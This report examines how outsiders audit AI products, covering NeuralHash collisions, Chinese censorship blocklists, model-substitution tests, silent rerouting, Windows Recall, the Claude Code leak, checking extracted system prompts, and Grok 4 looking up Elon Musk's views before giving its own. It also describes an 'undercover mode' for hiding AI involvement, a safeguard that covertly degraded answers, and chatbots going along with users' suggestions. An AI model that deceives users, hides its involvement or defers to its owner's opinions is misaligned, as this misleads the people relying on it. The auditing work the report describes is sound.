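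The more important findings about NeuralHash came years later from Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who report that it is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. If a 96-bit hash worked perfectly, a collection would need about 2^48 images (280 trillion) before two of them were likely to share a hash. Using photographs of celebrities' faces, they found several shared hashes after about 2^16 images (65,000), without altering any picture to force a match. They estimate that in a collection of one million ordinary face photos, about 0.06% would share a hash with a picture that looks different, rising to about 5.5% in a collection of 100 million. NeuralHash also failed on more than 20% of the pairs it should have matched. Apple reproduced all of the results and said it was looking for solutions.

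These figures are not directly comparable with Apple's 2021 claim that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was below one in a trillion per year. Apple's number is for a whole account, after 30 matches, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that such safeguards can greatly reduce errors. How much they help depends partly on whether the errors are independent, which is a poor assumption for a family album with forty near-identical photos of one child. The celebrity photos are a narrow sample, mostly frontal and with more than 70% showing white people, and nobody has yet repeated the test on the illegal images that the system was built to find.

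### Citizen Lab's work on Chinese apps

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, was studying hidden blocklists long before ChatGPT. Its *China Chats* (2013) tracked the keyword lists in two chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, for more than a year and a half. The filtering ran on users' own computers, so the lists were stored there too, and researchers could read the exact words and watch the companies add and remove them.

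Chinese companies' keyword blocklists differ widely, which is evidence against many observers' assumption that the government gave every company the same list. A summary of work by Knockel (2015) reports that 42 lists from four video platforms contained 17,547 different keywords, with very little overlap between companies. The TOM-Skype and Sina UC lists overlapped by only 3%. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) again found uneven censorship on three live-streaming apps, and by October 2016 the researchers had collected 19,464 keywords, according to the Open Technology Fund. Chinese law makes companies responsible for what users post but often defines the forbidden content vaguely, so each list is probably a company's own guess at what the authorities would punish.

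Individual developers, like companies, face pressure to censor. Citizen Lab's *An analysis of censorship in Chinese open source projects* (2018) found blocklists, many with more than 1,000 words, in code that individual developers had shared on GitHub.

Users could not have seen some of what the researchers found. Deibert writes in *What Lies Beneath China’s Live-Streaming Apps?* that when someone typed a banned word in the streaming app YY, the app sent the whole message to the company's servers with the names of the sender and the recipient. *'One app, two systems' for China app censorship* (2016) reports that the messaging app WeChat applied mainland China's rules to accounts registered there even when their owners were abroad. Two users in the same place could therefore be subject to different rules.

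This is a good model for research on AI filters because the group repeated its measurements, compared companies and published its data. It is harder to apply to hosted chatbots because their filters usually stay on the company's servers, so researchers have no list to collect.

### Filters and training in Chinese chatbots

When a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the cause may be a filter on the company's servers or the model's own training. Researchers can sometimes distinguish the two, because several Chinese companies let anyone download their models' parameters, usually called weights. Running the weights on another computer bypasses the company's servers, so any censorship that remains must come from the model. Censorship that appears only in the official app probably comes from a filter or the app's other settings.

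DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, appears to be censored both by filters and in its weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite answers on topics such as Tiananmen and the status of Taiwan. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), *R1dacted* (2025) found that censorship carried over to models distilled from R1, which a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused directly. The effects of training aren't permanent either, since independent groups have altered R1's behaviour without retraining it from scratch.

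The distinction between server filters and restrictions in the weights matters even to people who have never used DeepSeek's app. A business that builds a product on the free weights leaves DeepSeek's server filters behind but keeps any restrictions in the weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns of "censorship leakage", in which such a business passes those restrictions on without its customers knowing.

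The evidence is weaker when researchers don't have the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested only hosted versions of models, with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. One of them, Qwen3 Max, returned an error code on sensitive questions, which the researchers interpret as a filter stopping the questions before they reached the model. That is the most likely explanation, but HTTP 400 is a general code for a rejected request, and the researchers reached the models through an intermediary, so the error doesn't show who ran the filter. They acknowledge that their method may not fully separate filtering from training. Researchers face the same problem with American companies that keep their weights private.

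### What an exact rule can show

Researchers can work out some of a filter's rules by testing it, even when the list stays on the company's servers. Apple, for example, lets customers have a short message engraved on a new iPad or AirTag, and its website checks the text. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) tested this check in six regions and identified 1,105 keyword rules. In mainland China the service rejected "8964", a reference to the Tiananmen killings of 4 June 1989. In Taiwan it rejected a Chinese phrase for "supreme leader". Citizen Lab knew of no law in Taiwan that could justify political rules of this kind.

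A keyword rule provides clearer evidence than a system prompt probably could, because it gives the same result each time and anyone can check a finding by typing the phrase. Researchers can also observe unequal treatment directly by entering the same text in different regions and comparing the results.

Knowing the exact rules also lets researchers spot careless ones. Apple had banned ten Chinese names with the surname Zhang, most of no clear significance. Citizen Lab found the same names in a list used to censor a Chinese company's products, and concluded that Apple had probably copied them without understanding what it was banning. One of the Chinese video apps that Knockel examined blocked runs of English letters, apparently to stop web addresses, but the rule also blocked ordinary messages in English.

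Apple's chief privacy officer, Jane Horvath, replied that the company's systems "ensure local laws and customs are respected", according to the BBC's *Apple censors engraving service, report claims*. Munk School's *Engrave Condition* reports that Apple also said it largely curated its rules by hand, which is hard to reconcile with the ten Zhangs. Six months after the first report, Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) found that the political rules had disappeared in Taiwan but remained in Hong Kong. Apple may have had other reasons for the change, but the timing and the clear lack of a legal excuse in Taiwan suggest that the report had an effect.

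Even a long list of rules found by outside testing can be incomplete, because testers find only the rules that their own words trigger, and a person may overrule the program. In 2020 a Hong Kong customer ordered an engraving from Apple that read "liberate HKERS". The filter accepted it, but an Apple employee later phoned to say that "higher-ups did not approve".

### Does publishing a filter help people evade it?

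The main objection to this work is that publishing a filter also shows people how to get past it. One commenter on the Apple Intelligence files, who at first took them for a system that detects illegal images, worried that criminals could use them to alter such images until they passed. This fear is realistic for image matching. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that anyone who knows how a current perceptual hash works internally can easily construct both false matches and missed ones. If that helps someone share abuse images, it harms the victims.

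A filter stored on every phone was never really secret, and serious criminals can examine it themselves, but a convenient published copy still makes evasion easier for less skilled people. A stronger argument against secrecy is that, without outside testing, lawmakers have to rely on developers' own error rates, which can be wrong. The European Commission told the EU's Parliament and Council in 2023 that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used image matcher, wrongly flags at most one image in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by the tool's co-creator, which did not explain how he had arrived at it. Their own estimates of the error rate for face photos are many orders of magnitude higher.

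Researchers have decided how much to publish according to the harm it could do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel told Apple and Microsoft about their results and published the error rates, but withheld their scripts, which they share with legitimate researchers on request after an ethical review. NYU Tandon gave the number of words on Copilot's list and named the political ones, but did not print the slurs. Citizen Lab's researchers released all the keyword data from their work on streaming apps, which makes sense when the filter censors political speech, because helping users evade it is arguably a benefit.

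For most safety filters, publishing a summary seems better than publishing the full list. The public would learn most of what it needs to know from the number of rules, the kinds of content they cover and a few harmless messages they wrongly block. A safe harbour could make this a condition of protection. But readers cannot check a summary against the full list, so someone other than the researcher and the company should probably see that list.

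## What has been learned about model identity, rerouting and app code

Researchers can read a system prompt or blocklist once they recover it, but they can rarely read the setting that decides which model answers. They usually have to infer the model from its replies, unless the company has left evidence in the product's responses or in files on the user's computer.

### Testing which model answers

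Dozens of companies sell access to the same open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. Each model a provider offers through its API is called an endpoint. Large models are expensive to run. A provider can save money by quantising one (storing its parameters less precisely) or by running a cheaper model under the same name, and the customer sees only the replies.

Asking a model what it is isn't a reliable way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell three non-Llama models that they were Llama, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. Even without that prompt, models correctly answered questions about technical details such as their size less than 5% of the time.

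Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test instead. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two identical copies can give different replies to the same prompt. The auditor collects replies from the provider and from a reference copy, such as the weights Meta published, and asks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

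MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference replies to a prompt, q and q′ are two of the provider's replies to the same prompt, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word). MMD measures how much more the replies resemble others from their own source than replies from the other source, and is close to zero when the two sources are identical.

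For example, suppose the prompt asks for a colour in one word. The reference model replies "blue" three times and "green" once, and the provider's model replies "red" three times and "blue" once. Half of the pairs of replies from the same model match, but only 3 of the 16 pairs with one reply from each model do. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1875, or 0.625.

To judge whether 0.625 is large, the auditor can pool the eight replies and split them at random into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible splits, 10 give an MMD of at least 0.625, so chance alone would produce a value that large about 14% of the time. This 14% is the p-value, and it is weak evidence that the two sources differ. With eight replies from each source in the same proportions, the MMD is 0.77 and the p-value falls to about 1.4%.

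In simulations with an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. But when Cai and colleagues tried the test on smaller models, it usually missed quantised versions.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full precision and at a commonly accepted lower precision, and flagged the 11 that differed from both. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two companies, Fireworks and Together, had disclosed changes that could affect replies. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers declared this interest and published their code and data.

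### What a difference means

The 11 flagged endpoints did not necessarily run the wrong model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an auditing method, *IRIS*, that could tell providers of the same open-weight model apart in 14 of 15 pairs. *DiFR* (2025) lists harmless reasons for such differences, including the template that formats a conversation before it reaches the model.

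*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden system prompts added by a provider can also cause tests of this kind to wrongly flag honest companies. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that Gao's test had a false positive rate of 67% in those conditions. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the same criticism of several newer tests, which also compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence that 11 endpoints behaved differently from Meta's weights, but weak evidence that anyone cheated.

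Tests can also miss real substitution. A provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model, and no single reply would reveal it. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that when rival tests had to tolerate the same legitimate settings, they could not detect a provider that substituted 10% of its replies, even with 200 requests. An auditor who wants fewer false accusations may have to accept more missed substitutions or pay for more requests.

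Customers can also detect changes to a model when a service reports the probability the model gave to each likely next token. These probabilities reveal small changes that the text alone would not show. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked them hourly at 189 endpoints for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed.

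xAI and Fireworks did not reply when the researchers asked about some of the earlier cases. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, supply the figures it needs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that companies should disclose any systematic change that affects replies. This seems right for a service that researchers use in experiments, since they can't reproduce a result if the model's behaviour has changed, whatever the reason.

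The reference copy can change too. *KBF* (2026) found that answers from one of Alibaba's Qwen models differed from its earlier ones 1.7% of the time at first and 7.8% nine weeks later, and the researchers reproduced the shift on the official API. An auditor using the old answers could have blamed a reseller for a change the developer had made.

### Resellers and a mislabelled model

The strongest signs of substitution come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the replies come from. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They ran a fingerprint check, which compares replies with those of known models, on 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed and three more deviated substantially.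 On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three services.

Zhang and colleagues call some of these cases "deceptive model claims", but say the term describes a mismatch between the label and the evidence and doesn't establish what the operator intended. They also decline to extend the results to the other 14 services. The mismatch does harm whatever the operator intended, because researchers who report how safe GPT-5 is may have tested a different model, and neither they nor their readers can tell.

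Parikh's October 2026 audit of OpenRouter is more reassuring about ordinary providers. Parikh compared endpoints' one-word answers to everyday questions with the typical answers of 94 known models, and found that 92 of 96 endpoints most resembled the model their provider claimed to serve. This test is less strict than checking whether two sets of replies have the same distribution, so the result does not show that providers have become more honest since 2024. A stricter comparison in the same audit flagged 22 endpoints as different from other providers' endpoints for the same model, but 18 of those still most resembled the claimed model.

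One of the four exceptions is among the best-documented substitutions so far. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers typical of Google's Gemma 4, and its replies named Gemma or Google as their source. Its billed token counts also matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and within a week of Parikh's report the endpoint was no longer listed. The token counts are the strongest evidence, because models often get their own names wrong and a similar style shows only that a substitution is probable.

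The other exceptions show why it is risky to accuse a provider based on style alone. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, resembled the older Kimi K2. But three other providers' copies of K2.5 also resembled K2 when Parikh turned off their reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before answering, so the endpoint probably had reasoning turned off. The remaining two cases are unresolved, and one involves Mistral's own API.

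Billing records also suggest that a long, fixed passage of hidden text precedes every message to Grok 4.7. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7, compared with 12 on GPT-4o. Parikh could not see what the passage contained or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

### Cursor and Kimi

A company can also sell a model under its own name without saying what it built the model from. Resemblance is poor evidence of a model's origin here too. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model were each other's closest match, but this does not prove that Writer started from Qwen.

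The evidence was much better for Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026. A developer known as Fynn found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi after users pressed for an explanation. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

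In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor therefore had permission to use Kimi but had not disclosed that it did. Customers still had reason to care, because Composer 2 could have inherited political restrictions from Kimi, as products built on DeepSeek's weights can, although nobody appears to have shown that it did.

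Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models. Composer 2.5 followed in May. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) described it as built on the same version of Kimi, with 85% of the computing power going to Cursor's own training. Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

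### Silent rerouting

A company can also switch models between one message and the next. OpenAI announced part of its plan to do this on 2 September 2025, when it described a routing system for people in "acute distress". lex-au records that on 27 September users traced ChatGPT's redirected messages to an undocumented model, "gpt-5-chat-safety". In a reply that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley of OpenAI said the company was testing a system for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and compared it to ChatGPT's existing practice of sending hard questions to a reasoning model.

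The users had therefore discovered how widely OpenAI was using the router and which model it used, but not the idea of routing. The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description covered much more than acute distress. Someone writing a sad short story is also dealing with an emotional topic, and may have chosen GPT-4o for its style. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying users could not turn the router off.

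The rerouting may not have been entirely silent. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described seeing a notice that GPT-5 had written a reply, while the menu still showed GPT-4o. At least some users could apparently see that a switch had happened, but not why.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its coding agent in February 2026. A user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that requests for GPT-5.3-Codex were going to GPT-5.2, and cited a log entry with the older model's name. The user had first noticed that the replies seemed worse, but the log entry is better evidence. A commenter in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI's explanation that cybersecurity checks were rerouting some requests. The company said it planned to add notices to its Codex products.

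Anthropic went further in June 2026 by weakening a model's answers without switching models. A safeguard in Claude Fable 5 reduced the quality of its help with certain requests about developing advanced AI, in a way that was "not visible to the user", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company had described the safeguard in the 319-page system card, a report published with the model, so nobody had to reverse engineer it. Silicon Canals noted that it was disclosed nowhere else.

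Outsiders would have struggled to find this safeguard by testing. A test with 200 requests can miss even 10% substitution, and 0.03% is three requests in 10,000. AI researchers were the most likely to encounter the safeguard, which could distort their evaluations. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that, after researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8. The article describes the affected requests as suspected distillation. The drawback of the change is that people can probe a visible safeguard more easily.

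A notice that the model has been switched doesn't fully explain why. Anthropic says its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. An outside tester who varies only the wording of a question could therefore misidentify the cause.

### Windows Recall

Researchers can examine software more directly when it runs on their own computers. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots and uses AI to make them searchable. Microsoft said the data would be encrypted and stay on the device. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined the feature before its launch and found that it stored the data in a plaintext database, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft should recall Windows Recall*.

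Both statements were true. Microsoft was relying on BitLocker, which encrypts the whole disk and so protects a stolen laptop that is switched off. Once the owner has logged in, Windows decrypts the files for the programs that person runs, so a malicious program could read the database too. Tsai reports in *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* that another researcher, Alex Hagenah, released a demonstration that collected everything Recall had recorded on a laptop.

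On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Willison (2024) noted that Microsoft would also encrypt the database itself and require a face scan to open the search feature. According to a timeline by Voss, Microsoft then withdrew Recall from that month's launch and did not release the redesigned version generally until April 2025. Few findings about AI products have had such a clear effect. Beaumont and Hagenah showed that a specific promise was misleading, others could check the evidence on their own machines, and Microsoft changed the design before most customers had used it.

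The dispute continued in 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Hagenah said an ordinary Windows user account was enough to extract the contents of the redesigned database, and that Microsoft denied that this was a vulnerability. They may disagree mainly about what the redesign was supposed to prevent. But if a program running as the logged-in user can still read the screenshots, many people would expect Microsoft to say so plainly.

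### Claude Code's source

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on the company's servers. Software companies usually scramble such code before publishing it. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 with a source map, a debugging file that links scrambled code to the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file on 31 March and announced it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

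The file exposed about 512,000 lines of code. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic called the mistake "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it involved no sensitive customer data. The company took down the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. BeyondMachines reports that an earlier version had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

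Outsiders analysed a leak here rather than extracting the code themselves. Anthropic had put the means of reading the original code in a public package, so Shou did not have to reverse engineer the program's logic from the scrambled version. Anthropic confirmed that the code was genuine, whereas hobbyists who extract system prompts can rarely establish that theirs are. But the episode is poor evidence of how much outsiders could learn from a correctly packaged product.

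The code covered the agent's structure, its connections to other tools and the logic it uses to carry out tasks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) adds that the code included system prompts and switches for unreleased features. All of this is part of the software around the model, so it could help explain what Claude Code does on a user's machine, but not how Anthropic trained Claude.

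Accounts of the code differ even where everyone had the same text. TBPN Digest's *Claude Code source code leaked to NPM via accidentally published map file* (2026) describes an "undercover mode" meant to hide Claude Code's involvement in projects. BeyondMachines says the mode stops the AI from revealing internal code names when Anthropic's employees use it on open-source projects, which is closer to ordinary company secrecy. One set of instructions could do both, but TBPN Digest leaves out who can turn the mode on, so its description sounds like a deception available to any customer.

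### Features in use and dormant code

The same problem affects most findings from app code. Companies often ship code that does not run. They may be preparing a feature for later, testing it on employees or a small group of customers, or may have abandoned an experiment without removing its code. A feature flag is a setting that turns such code on or off. The company can often change it from its own servers, so two people with identical copies of an app may have different features.

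Claude Code's source contained two features called Kairos and autoDream. *Inside Claude Code* rightly treats them as potential future features and describes separately how the tool works now. TBPN Digest lists code names, planned features and undercover mode together as things the leak exposed, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that all of them were running on customers' computers.

A researcher needs evidence from the running product, or confirmation from the company, to report that a feature is in use. The Kimi identifier was good evidence because it appeared in responses that Cursor was sending to users. The log entry naming GPT-5.2 likewise recorded an actual request. By contrast, the NeuralHash code in iPhones was evidence that Apple had shipped the code, but not that Apple was using it to scan anyone's photos.

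Dormant code can still matter. Most people did not yet have Recall when Beaumont examined it, but Microsoft had announced a launch date and intended to turn the feature on by default, so waiting to report the flaw would have exposed more people to it. Kairos and autoDream are different because a flag in leaked code doesn't commit Anthropic to releasing either feature. A careful researcher would state the version examined, whether anyone had seen the feature running and for which users, and would describe any feature not seen running as code that the company had written but might never use.

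## How findings are checked, and how they compare with what companies publish

When someone posts a chatbot's hidden instructions online, the text may be the company's exact words, an old or incomplete copy, or something the model made up. Readers usually have one or more of four kinds of evidence to help them decide, listed in the table from weakest to strongest. The order is only a rule of thumb, because evidence can prove that a company wrote a text without proving that its customers' chatbots used it.

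| Evidence | What it can establish | Errors it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | That the model produced this text | Invented or missing passages, or text the model found elsewhere |
| Matching copies from independent observers | That the text is unlikely to be a random invention | Passages missing from every copy, collectors copying each other, an old or experimental version |
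| Text in files the company shipped | That the company distributed the text | Text that the running product does not use |
| Confirmation by the company | That the company accepts the text as its own | A selective or self-serving account of what the text was for |

### Weighing an extracted prompt

When a model repeats its instructions, it generates the text as it would any other answer, so it can invent or drop passages. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version in xAI's $300-a-month plan, would not show its system prompt. The model agreed when the user suggested that its instructions forbade this, but that is weak evidence because chatbots tend to go along with what users suggest. Willison at first took the report as evidence of secrecy, but then added that the app might have failed to display the prompt's formatting tags. Another user's screenshot appeared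 to show the prompt, but Heavy could have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

Agreement between several copies of a prompt is better evidence. A prompt invented by the model would usually change from one attempt to the next, because the model's wording varies. Copies from different people's accounts also help rule out text from one user's saved preferences. In their audit of 88 products, Lin and colleagues measured agreement as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two copies. Twelve prompts overlapped by more than 90% with a copy in another collection, and eight of those were nearly identical.

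A genuine copy can get a low score. The audit's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, while another collection's had 237,000 because it included full descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer copy contained every character of the shorter one, the two would score only 60%. A high score can also mislead, because hobbyists share what they find and two identical copies may come from a single extraction. Copies can also match but be incomplete if the model leaves out the same section every time.

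A copy that nobody has reproduced may still fit other observations, as with the unconfirmed GPT-5 prompt of August 2025. GPT-5's answers gave the current date and an answer-length setting of about three out of ten, both of which were in the copy. Neither detail proves much alone, but an invented prompt would probably not have matched both.

Text from a shipped file is almost certainly genuine, but like other app code it may not be in use. In February 2025 Willison found a prompt inside Windsurf, a code editor made by Codeium, that cast the model as a programmer who desperately needed money for their mother's cancer treatment and whose predecessor had been killed for careless work. A Windsurf engineer replied that the text was "purely for r&d" and that the company did not use it in production. That is plausible, but outsiders had no other evidence for it.

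A company's confirmation of a finding is most convincing when it embarrasses the company, as when xAI admitted that Grok's prompt had shielded Musk and Trump. Statements that play down a finding or blame one employee are less convincing, because the company has a reason to make them whether or not they are true.

Two genuine copies can also differ. Companies test new versions on some of their users, and a prompt may include extra sections for features a user has turned on. Prompts also change over time. Anthropic has published one version of its Claude Opus 5 prompt that names Fable 5 among the newest models and another that names Fable 5.2. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues list edits to the Grok prompt on X on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. The first removed a line encouraging politically incorrect claims, and the second added a similar one. An undated copy from that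 week could be genuine but differ from the prompt behind the answer that someone wants to explain. A useful report therefore gives the date, the product, the type of account and the features that were on.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions, July 2025

Even a complete and current prompt may not explain what a chatbot does. Shortly after xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard posted a video in which he asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*, the screen showed "Considering Elon Musk's views", and Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts before it answered "Israel".

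Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got the same behaviour on his first attempt, using a subscription he had just bought. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. Engadget, in *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, reported that one step in another user's screenshot read "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

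Neither the prompt that Grok showed Willison nor its description of its search tool mentioned Musk, although an instruction to consult him was the obvious explanation. The prompt directed Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Both the prompt and the description were Grok's own account, so a passage could have been missing. However, the prompt allowed Grok to discuss its instructions with users who asked, which made deliberate concealment less likely.

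Willison's best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

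This account is believable, and an outsider had reached it before the company published it. But it doesn't explain why Grok used its owner's views to guide its answers. The habit may have come from training, or the prompt's warning about media bias may have pushed the model towards other sources. xAI fixed the problem by editing the prompt, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company can also use a prompt to suppress a fault that began in training, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's flattery.

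### What a before-and-after comparison would need to show

Testing Grok before and after xAI's edit could have shown whether the new instruction worked, but it would have taken many runs, because the same question can produce different results. Willison knew of four runs from before the edit. In three, Grok looked up Musk, and in the other it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

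Grok looked up Musk in three of the four known runs before the edit. Suppose a tester had asked four more times after the edit and Grok had never looked him up. If the edit had no effect, all three searches would still fall in the first four runs about 7% of the time, because this happens in 4 of the 56 ways to place three searches among eight runs. If Grok had looked up Musk in 15 of 20 runs before the edit and in none of 20 afterwards, the probability would be less than one in a million. The four known runs are also a poor baseline, because people are more likely to post a surprising answer than an ordinary one.

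The tester would also have to keep the wording, model version, subscription and search settings the same. Wording affected Grok's answers. When Willison asked whom one should support, instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long answer with a table comparing the two sides' arguments. Howard found that Grok did not check Musk's views on less sensitive topics, so questions on those topics could serve as a control. If those answers also changed after the edit, xAI had probably altered something else at the same time.

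A better test would run the old and new prompts on the same model over the same period, in random order. Outsiders can come close to this through the API, where developers write their own system prompts. But xAI inserts some text there too, so only the company could run the test with full control over the prompt.

If the searches stopped, the tester would know that the new instruction suppressed them, but not what had caused them. To show that an existing instruction caused the searches, the tester would have to remove only that instruction, see the searches stop, and ideally see them return after putting it back.

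Research on how well models follow system prompts is another reason for caution. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims. Some studies report that clear priorities help models resolve conflicts between instructions. Others report that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, or follow low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to meet a principle but the product does not reliably behave that way. For example, Grok 4's prompt called for sources representing all parties, yet Grok searched for Elon Musk's opinions.

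### What companies publish voluntarily

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. It keeps the old versions online with their dates. For example, in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) points to a page for Claude Haiku 4.5 with the original prompt from October 2025 and an update from January 2026.

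The text Anthropic publishes omits the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork, as well as the descriptions of the tools Claude can call. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) considers the tool descriptions arguably more important than the published text for people who want to get the most out of the product. He listed 23 such tools in April 2026.

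The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned the tool that lets Claude end a conversation. But when Willison asked the model about the tool in September, its answer included detailed rules for using it. According to that answer, the rules came from blocks of text that are included depending on which features are on, and other blocks cover memory and web search. This is only Claude's own account, but it is supported by the published prompt for Fable 5, which had mentioned the tool, and by a hobbyist's copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, which includes sections on searching and on sensitive information.

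Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared that copy with its predecessor. The newer one treats a user's salary and savings balance as sensitive financial details, but allows Claude to store their rent or mortgage payment. This would matter to anyone wondering what Claude might remember about their money, but the passage seems to be in the part of the prompt that Anthropic leaves out of its published version.

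xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. By that November its public repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok account that replies to people on X, a feature that explains posts, and the text that xAI inserts for API customers. In April 2026 Willison nevertheless called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. He did not say why he left out xAI.

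The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced products in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Willison's remark suggests that this had not changed by April 2026. Anyone who ran Meta's open-weight models could write their own prompt, but Meta did not disclose the one for its own service, according to an earlier edition of the institute's comparison. OpenAI discloses the prompt of its coding agent, Codex, but not ChatGPT's, while Anthropic discloses its chatbot's prompt but not its coding agent's.

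### When published and deployed text differ

In the clearest documented mismatch, xAI partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a prompt line about offending politically correct people, but it had never put that line in its public repository. The company updated the repository by hand, which Willison called "clearly not adequate". He suggested that new prompts should appear there automatically when xAI put them into use.

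The omission may have been an oversight, or the line may have belonged to a part of the prompt that xAI did not publish. Either way, people who relied on the repository were studying the wrong text, as Willison was when he first guessed at the cause. The episode also weakens any argument that relies on a published prompt containing no bad instructions, because such an argument works only if the publication is complete and up to date.

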